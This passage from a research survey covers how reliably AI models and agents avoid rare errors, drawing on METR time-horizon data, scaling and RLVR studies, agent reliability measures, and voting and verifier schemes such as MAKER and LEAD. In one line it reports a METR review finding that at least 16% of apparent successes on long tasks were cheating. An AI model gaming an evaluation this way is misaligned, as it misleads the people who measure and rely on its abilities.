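| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the earlier release, the estimate from different batches was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Given this estimate, the task length at which GPT-5 succeeds twice in a row half the time is about 81% of its ordinary 50% horizon, compared with 50% under a constant hazard.

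An analysis of four runs, rather than two, suggests the same conclusion. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría presents the ratio as a gap in reliability and makes no claim about hazards. The ratio also comes from the same METR runs, so it is not independent evidence.

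The main reason for caution is that, in the later release, the result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks with measured human times (bottom row of the table). Zhao could not identify the cause. Random errors in the human times should have made a rising hazard harder to find.

The test also assumes that two runs of the same task are independent once we know how hard the task is. Runs that start together may share a server fault or nearly identical sampling, and such shared causes would make a constant hazard look like a rising one, so Zhao repeated the analysis with runs from different batches, which started more than an hour apart. A direct check found no sign of extra agreement within batches, but it would usually have missed a moderate amount.

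The analysis also assumes that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length, that METR did not rerun hard tasks more often in a way that depends on length, and that the single-run curve is log-logistic. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes casts some doubt on the log-logistic assumption. Zhao tried dropping it, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful.

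The most important assumption in interpreting k as a change during a run is that a short task behaves like the start of a long one. For example, the first 10 minutes of a one-hour task must carry the same risk as a 10-minute task of the same kind. We cannot test this with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. The assumption is also hard to believe for a suite whose shortest tasks are single questions and whose longest are whole programming projects.

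Suppose instead that each task is either within an agent's ability or beyond it. Two runs of the same task then always have the same result, so the curves for one run and two runs coincide and the estimate of 1/k is zero. Zhao's test would indicate the steepest possible rise in hazard, although no run became riskier as it went on. METR's data partly resemble this extreme case, since repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail. The low estimates of 1/k could therefore mean either that errors compound within a run or that difficulty for an AI model grows faster than human working time.

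To decide between them, Zhao proposes cutting a task off at several points and running each version repeatedly. Researchers could also insert errors into some runs to see whether the agent recovers. The step-by-step experiments on running totals and ledgers already do something similar, but only for simple, repetitive work.

### The 99% horizon of an agent with a 10-hour horizon

This debate is unsettled. Mahendrakar (2026), a preprint that Zhao cites, argues that the rival accounts describe different levels of the same data. On this view, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast of high reliability depends on it.

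Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. Under a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is

600 minutes × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 9 minutes

On METR's curve, a success rate of 99% means that (t/h)^β equals 1/99, so the 99% horizon is

600 minutes / 99^(1/β)

This is about 6 minutes if the slope is 1 and 17 seconds if it is 0.6. The lower slope is realistic because Zhao estimated it for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours in the same analysis. The table also includes a Weibull curve and two other success rates.

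| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 hour | 17 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The largest and smallest estimates of the horizon differ about threefold at an 80% success rate, thirtyfold at 99% and more than a hundredfold at 99.9%. When Ord compared curves fitted to the same data, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve did. He slightly preferred the Weibull because its mechanism seemed more plausible, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

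### How long high reliability would take to arrive

We can also express these gaps as waiting times. If every horizon doubles at the same rate, the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon of 10 hours after as many doublings as now separate the two. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and Moss estimated 4.3 months from more recent models. The table uses doubling times of 4 and 7 months.

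| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 6.6 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 10.2 | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |

A thirtyfold disagreement about today's 99% horizon thus amounts to a difference in timing of 1.6 years at the faster doubling rate and 2.9 years at the slower one. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 3.3 doublings under a constant hazard, or 1.1 to 1.9 years. With a slope of 0.6, it takes 5.6 doublings, or 1.9 to 3.2 years.

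These waiting times assume that the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 207 and 204 days, but nobody has measured a doubling time at 99%. The shape may be changing. In the later release, Zhao estimates a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and a slope of 0.90 for o3, compared with 664 minutes and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. If both curves are extended, the 99% horizon is about 70 seconds for o3 and about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6.

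The stronger model probably looks less reliable on short tasks because most of its failures are on long tasks. Those long tasks largely determine its slope, and the formula then applies that slope to tasks of a few seconds. Nguyen and Fithian report that giving all AI models the same slope predicts held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. With a common slope, the model with the longer 50% horizon always has the longer 99% horizon too, but only because the formula requires it.

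Measuring success rates directly would avoid having to choose a curve. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of one length without a failure to show that it succeeds on more than 99% of tasks of that length. But METR's later release has 228 tasks across all lengths. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the Weibull curve from the log-logistic one on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 of them.

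## Whether larger and better-trained models make fewer rare errors

A newer model usually makes fewer mistakes than an older one, but developers change several things between releases. The newer model may be larger, have had more training in reasoning, and write more before it answers. It also benefits from better data and many smaller improvements. To find out which change reduces rare errors, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the others fixed, which few experiments do.

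The same gain in accuracy also removes a larger share of the remaining errors when accuracy is already high. Each row of the table shows a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Failures per 10,000 answers | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.9% | 1,000 to 910 | 9% |
| 98% | 98.9% | 200 to 110 | 45% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 100 to 10 | 90% |

Raising a benchmark score from 99% to 99.9% removes nine failures in ten, while raising it from 90% to 90.9% removes fewer than one in ten, even though both gains look the same on a chart. Scores near 100% can also hide large differences between models. Three models all answered more than 99.9% of the fish questions correctly, but their failure rates differed by as much as a factor of 2.4.

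### Model size

The clearest evidence comes from families of models that differ mainly in size. Sinha and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones that were also nearly perfect on the first turn, and these gains did not seem to shrink as models got larger. Extra knowledge can't explain the difference, because the prompt supplied every value the models needed.

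These errors were still far from rare. Even Qwen3-32B had a 50% horizon of less than 15 turns, which implies an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn.

One possible explanation for the greater reliability of larger models is that they contain several internal circuits for the same calculation, whose errors partly cancel. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this redundancy by taking a majority vote of many answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn. They used enough answers to match the amount of text the model would have produced by writing out its steps. Voting helped only slightly, and the model remained less reliable than a larger one.

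This result suggests that many of the errors were systematic. If a model made random errors on 5% of turns, a majority vote of five would be wrong at most 0.12% of the time, and the 50% horizon would rise from about 14 turns to about 600.

Size also helped much less when a model had to do several additions at once without writing anything down. DeepSeek-V3 has 670 billion parameters and Kimi K2 about a trillion, but neither could add more than six values in a single turn. The much smaller Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B had the same limit.

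Serval measured lower error rates by running the ledger task on Qwen3 models of different sizes, again with thinking switched off. The table gives the hazard of a first duplicate error after step 173, with 20 runs per model.

| Parameters | First errors | Steps at risk | Hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 18 | 1,402 | 1.3% |
| 14 billion | 5 | 3,223 | 0.16% |
| 32 billion | 2 | 4,344 | 0.05% |

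The hazard for the largest model was 28 times lower than for the 8-billion-parameter model. The difference between the two larger models could be due to chance, because together they made only seven errors.

Other components did not improve in the same way. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs of the 4-billion-parameter model and in no runs of the 8-billion and 14-billion models, but it failed in two runs of the 32-billion model. Serval had predicted no failures at that size.

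The 32-billion-parameter model also tended to fail early or not at all. Five of its runs had an error of some kind within 25 steps, and six had none in 400 steps. If the risk of a first error had stayed at its early level, only about 1% of runs would have finished without an error, instead of 30%. Some sets of records may have been harder for the model than others. Serval treats the pattern as tentative because it was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing many hypotheses.

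### Is there a power law for rare errors?

If the failure rate followed a power law in training compute, developers could predict how much more compute they would need to reach a target failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute. Cutting failures tenfold would then take 100 times as much compute if b is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much if b is 0.25.

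Researchers have found scaling laws for a model's average loss, which measures how well it predicts the next token. Nobody has established one for the error rate on simple reasoning tasks. Average loss is a poor substitute, because a model can get slightly better at predicting ordinary text without making fewer arithmetic mistakes. Sinha and colleagues declined to propose a scaling law for horizons because they had at most four model sizes from any family.

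Serval's results show how little such data can establish. If we fit a power law in the number of parameters, the exponent is about 3.8 between 8 and 14 billion parameters and about 1.5 between 14 and 32 billion. But the 95% interval for the hazard ratio between the two larger models is about 0.6 to 35, so the second exponent could be anywhere from below zero to above 4. Serval does not claim that each increase in size changes the hazard by a constant factor.

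A convincing test would need several models that differ only in size, a nearly perfect answer key, and about 100 failures from each model. For a model that fails once in 100,000 runs, collecting that many failures would take about ten million runs.

### Training to reason and thinking for longer

Written reasoning makes a much larger difference than size on the running-total task when a model has to add many values in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while R1 passed 100. R1 had extra training in reasoning and also wrote more before answering, so the gap reflects both changes. Models without that training could also do far more steps when Sinha and colleagues asked them to write out their work, so writing accounts for part of the gain. The models that completed the most steps had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

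The table shows how many values each of four leading thinking models could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The results are from 2025 and include none of the leading models of 2026. The last column shows the per-step error rate that the independent-step model would imply.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
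| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The implied error rates are rough because the researchers scored the final total, and a model could have corrected mistakes along the way. The models also came from different companies and differed in size, training and amount of reasoning, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the fivefold gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

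Writing out their reasoning helped models with matrix multiplication as well as addition. Sinha and colleagues had models multiply a chain of two-by-two matrices. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two, while those that reasoned first could multiply many more.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without a written chain of thought, which removes the effect of longer reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, though a 98% score still allows one failure in 50. Released models are therefore improving even without more thinking per question, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of size, data and training.

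### How reinforcement learning changes the remaining errors

Much recent reasoning training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question several times, a program checks each answer, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. We might expect this to remove random failures more easily than systematic ones, because a model that gets a question right in 90% of runs produces plenty of correct attempts to reinforce, while one that always makes the same mistake produces none.

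*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) partly supports this expectation. It argues that RLVR can make a model nearly certain to succeed on some problems and less likely to succeed on others. This would explain why some trained models do better than the original model when each gets one attempt per problem, but worse when each gets many attempts and needs only one success.

A made-up example shows how polarisation could affect rare errors. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 questions, 100 fail in 10% of runs, another 10 fail in 80%, and the rest never fail. After training, the 100 fail in 0.1% of runs and the 10 fail in 99%.

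| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with one run | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate with a majority vote of three | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Chance that a failure recurs on a second run | 41% | 98% |

Users who ask once would see 44% fewer failures, but those who take a vote would see only 15% fewer. Nearly all the remaining failures would be systematic. This would match the bias and variance study's finding that larger Qwen3 models' remaining errors on easy questions were more systematic.

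However, RLVR removes some failures that look systematic. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Some problems that the model had never solved became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable as training continued. After training only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, the model could solve more problems from difficult benchmarks than before.

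Problems that the original model solves only occasionally seem to be most at risk. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training on a limited number of attempts can destroy these rare successes. It proposes a safeguard that keeps the model's original behaviour on such problems and strengthens the favoured answer only where the evidence supports it.

RLVR may also leave the source of an error in place. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studied arithmetic and concluded that the training changes a model's final answers but not how the model represents reasoning errors internally.

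Most of this evidence concerns problems that models often fail, so it does not establish what happens to questions that a model already answers correctly 99.9% of the time. The model may learn very little from such questions. In GRPO, a common form of this training, each attempt is scored relative to other attempts at the same question, so a question has no effect if every attempt gets the same mark. With eight attempts and a failure rate of 0.1%, all eight succeed 99.2% of the time.

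Mistakes in the checking program matter more as real errors become rarer. If a model is wrong 0.1% of the time and the checker rejects 1% of correct answers, about ten correct answers count as failures for every wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that random checking errors mostly slow training down, although they can lower the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. Wrong answers that the checker accepts are more dangerous when the model can learn to produce them, because training can then create a systematic failure, and accuracy may level off or collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found slower training, plateaus and collapses in controlled experiments on arithmetic with systematic checking errors.

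### Horizons of released models

Time horizons combine the effects of all four causes, since each new release may differ in all of them. The table gives METR's values as of October 2026 for six recent models, as compiled in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column divides the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
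|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
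| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold. However, a model with a longer 50% horizon does not always have a longer 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals overlap so widely that this could be chance.

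METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, but METR expects them to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. If they do, and the slope of METR's curve is 1, a 3.8-fold longer horizon divides the failure rate on short tasks by about 3.8, which adds 0.6 of a nine. With a slope of 0.6, it adds about a third of a nine.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so no precise figure is possible for Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. David Rein of METR also called the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cheating is also a problem. Metavert summarises a METR review in which at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

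The measured rate of progress also depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the previous set of tasks. The new set lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

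Models may also be improving more slowly at everyday work than at METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data show the 80% horizon on real research work growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. However, people may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved.

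### Accuracy and reliability in agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents become more dependable as they become more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

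Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar actions and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
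- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously in the other 1%.

Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents usually coped with tool failures, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Their stated confidence became more realistic, though on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage in accuracy was larger. Larger models did better on most measures but were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent.

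How the study measures consistency may explain part of this result. If a share p of the runs of a task succeed, the consistency of its outcome is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 when all five runs agree and 0.36 when four succeed. An agent that always fails a task therefore gets a perfect score on it, while a better agent that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04, although most users would prefer it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task, which would be another reason for the weak effect of size.

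The overall score also doesn't show how many nines of reliability an agent has. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it, and other parts measure whether an agent acts in the same order or spends a similar amount each time. An agent could improve from 99% to 99.9% accuracy while its overall score barely changed.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. They say they could be wrong because reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy, and a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

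Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs separate measures because current agents are far from failure-free. A common objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, and they agree that this is true of a model that never fails. Of two agents with the same accuracy, the one that always fails on the same known tasks is easier to deploy safely than the one that fails unpredictably.

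METR's expectation about high-reliability horizons is more optimistic. Progress need not be slow even if each additional nine of reliability is equally hard to gain. Metavert reports that METR currently estimates a doubling time of 129 days. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling at that pace, an agent that now succeeds on 90% of tasks of some length would reach 99.999% in 4.7 years under a constant hazard, or in about 8 years on METR's curve with a slope of 0.6.

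The agent study has too few tasks to measure failure rates this low, so it can't show which of these views is right. Even if an agent had succeeded on all 191 tasks, that would have shown only that its failure rate is probably below 1.6%.

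## Lowering the error rate by splitting tasks and voting

A user who needs more reliability than any available model offers can get it by combining many calls to an unreliable one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this approach to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

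The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and six disks take 63. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the leading reasoning models of 2025 could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks when they had to produce the whole solution themselves.

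### How MAKER works

MAKER combines three techniques:

1. **One step per call.** Each call gives the model a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the new position. The model never sees the earlier history, so a growing context cannot raise the error rate.
2. **Voting.** The software asks the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.
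3. **Red flags.** The software discards any reply that is too long or wrongly formatted, and asks again.

The strategy in the prompt is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

### The voting formula

Suppose that on every step the model gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer with probability e = 1 − p. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes exchanged, in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/e)^k times as likely as its mirror image. This gives

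chance that a step is correct = p^k / (p^k + e^k)

For a task of s steps, the chance that every step is correct is this number raised to the power s. The table applies the formula to a model with 99% accuracy per step.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Error rate per step after voting | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
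| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A fixed majority vote of three would still get about 3 steps in 10,000 wrong. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces that to about one in a million, and it needs hardly any more votes because the software collects extra ones only where the answers disagree.

The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At 99% accuracy, a 95% chance of success needs a lead of 4 for a million steps and 6 for a billion. But small steps are essential. If each call had to produce m steps, two replies would count as votes for the same answer only if they matched on all m. With the same lead, the total cost would rise by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy, that is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

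The formula assumes that votes on the same step are independent, that every step is equally hard, and that the model is right more than half the time. It also treats all wrong answers as the same answer, which is cautious because wrong votes split among several answers are less likely to win.

### Choosing a model before the full run

A million-step run is expensive, so Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rate of nine models on a random sample of steps. A program could mark the answers because the strategy determines the right move in every position. The error rate per step barely changed as the number of disks increased.

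Meyerson and colleagues used these error rates to calculate the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and what the run would cost. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Error rate per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
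| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |

The price per token was a poor guide to the total cost. The cheapest proprietary model per token was gpt-4.1-nano, but it needed so many more votes that the full run would have cost 12 times as much as with gpt-4.1-mini. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, which does not use a separate reasoning stage. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have been cheaper, but the service hosting it was less reliable.

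With an error rate of 0.22% and a lead of 3, the formula gives a 98.9% chance of solving the puzzle. To check that errors were random, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps. No step went wrong in both runs, although that error rate implies about 22 errors in each.

Finding no consistently wrong step among 10,000 was encouraging but could not guarantee success, because one such step would have ruined the full run. By the rule of three, the result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.03%, or about 300 such steps in the full puzzle.

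### The hardest step

In the full run, three votes settled the vast majority of steps, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with further votes. But step 10,241 took 18 votes. If every step had an error rate of 0.22%, the chance of any step needing more than nine votes would have been only about 0.2%.

The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong sample replies, the model took the first disk in one list, number 14, to be the top one, but the top disk was number 2, so it illegally moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two wrong answers contained this same move but placed disk 13 at different ends of the list, so they counted as separate candidates.

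If those were the only wrong answers, the right answer had between 8 and 10 of the 18 votes when it won, and the two wrong answers together had the other 8 to 10. Further votes after the decision increased the right answer's lead, so it seems to have been the most common answer, but the run came close to the limit of what voting can correct.

A single successful run shows only that the success rate is probably above 5%. The votes provide more evidence because they show that nearly every step was settled quickly and that a few were much harder than the rest.

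### How well the red flags worked

Meyerson and colleagues expected confused replies to make the same mistakes. In one reply, the model wrongly concluded that three moves were legal when the rules allow only one, then kept contradicting itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

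Long replies were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and all steps equally hard, we would expect only one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. There were many more when the software accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of the excess.

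Red flags therefore reduced the correlation between errors but did not eliminate it, as step 10,241 shows. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, but they did not test either in this run. Different models share many errors, so mixing them would help less than if their errors were independent.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on 1 step in 100,000. These steps hardly change the average error rate, but a million-step task contains about ten of them.

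On such a step, the right answer wins 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% with a lead of 3, and 2% with a lead of 10. Even with a single vote, the chance of getting all ten right is about 1 in 10,000, and increasing k lowers it further. Evidence that some failures repeat on the same inputs, such as the multiplication by 2/7, is therefore more worrying for this method than a high average error rate.

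Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers must swap places along a row with one empty cell. They gave the models the strategy, asked for one move per call, and used the same voting rule with a lead of 3. Each model usually made 50 attempts at each puzzle size.

| Model and checkers per side | Moves | One answer per step | Voting | Voting with lookahead (LEAD) |
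|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

These puzzles have fewer than 300 moves, yet voting failed completely on two of them. Most steps had almost no errors, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few. For GPT-5.2, voting succeeded every time with 14 checkers per side, never with 15, and nearly every time with 16. A smooth curve fitted to the other sizes would not have predicted the failure at 15.

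The mistakes were simple. When a move joined a checker to a long block of the same colour, o4-mini tended to omit a checker from the new position, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that it might help to number the checkers, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi. The difficult steps differed between models, so voting across models might work better than taking more votes from one model.

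Their own remedy, LEAD, first prompts the model for several single-step answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it has the model write out the next eight steps, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote on the step in question. Starting earlier can make a hard step easier. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two steps earlier.

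Because of this extra work, LEAD with 12 checkers per side used 4.4 times as many tokens as ordinary voting with o4-mini. LEAD also finds the hard steps only when the initial answers disagree. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 17 initial answers will be that wrong answer 42% of the time, and LEAD will accept it without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé ran into this problem on GPT-5.2's largest puzzle and had to raise the number of initial answers from 17 to 70.

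The comparison does not fully test MAKER, because the voting system did not use MAKER's red flags. MAKER's software also rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the checkers would have caught the missing and extra pieces that caused most of the errors.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues agree, but say they wanted to test whether a system of language models can carry out a very long task, and a puzzle with known answers is convenient for that. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the result has no direct practical use, since the method is only worth using on steps that ordinary code cannot do.

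Another objection is that real work often tolerates a few mistakes. They reply that some safety-critical work does not, and that demanding zero errors exposes kinds of failure an average would hide. Step 10,241 supports the second point.

It matters more that people supplied both the plan and the division into steps. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose laboratory led the work, describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and lists planning and verification as future work. Meyerson and colleagues separated execution from planning so they could tell which had failed. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps.

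They also tried a version in which the model itself divides the problem. Some calls propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the six-digit pairs. Voting helped, but a 5% failure rate on six-digit multiplication is still far above one error in a million steps.

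Finally, MAKER can count votes only because each step has one short, exact answer. Two good paragraphs or two working programs rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues propose using a language model to decide which answers are equivalent. That model would make its own errors, and if it repeatedly grouped a wrong answer with the right one, more votes would not help.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

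A verifier checks each answer separately, so it can accept a right answer that the model rarely gives. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. On many problems, the model gave the right answer only occasionally, so a majority vote would miss it, but a good verifier could find it.

Verifiers differ in how often they accept wrong answers. A formal proof checker tests every inference against fixed rules, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof, although the proof may not be of the statement the user intended. Unit tests run a program on selected inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* notes that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

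Model judges offer even weaker guarantees. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory for networks in which local checks are sound, meaning an agent may fail to certify an answer but never certifies a wrong one. The theory excludes debates between language models because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. The paper treats MAKER as similar in structure to the networks the theory covers, but notes that votes are repeated random samples, not guaranteed checks.

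Suppose that a system keeps asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Let e be the model's error rate on the question, f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and a the chance that it accepts a right one. If each verdict is independent, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × a)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so making more attempts can't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones lowers an error rate of 1% to about 0.01%. But on a question that the model gets wrong 99% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

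Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit on two sets of programming problems whose unit tests miss some errors. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests. Repeated sampling therefore could not raise a weak model to the accuracy that a strong enough model achieved on its first attempt. When the scoring penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

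More attempts can do harm. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of 900 questions and can never solve another 100. The verifier accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions without an answer |
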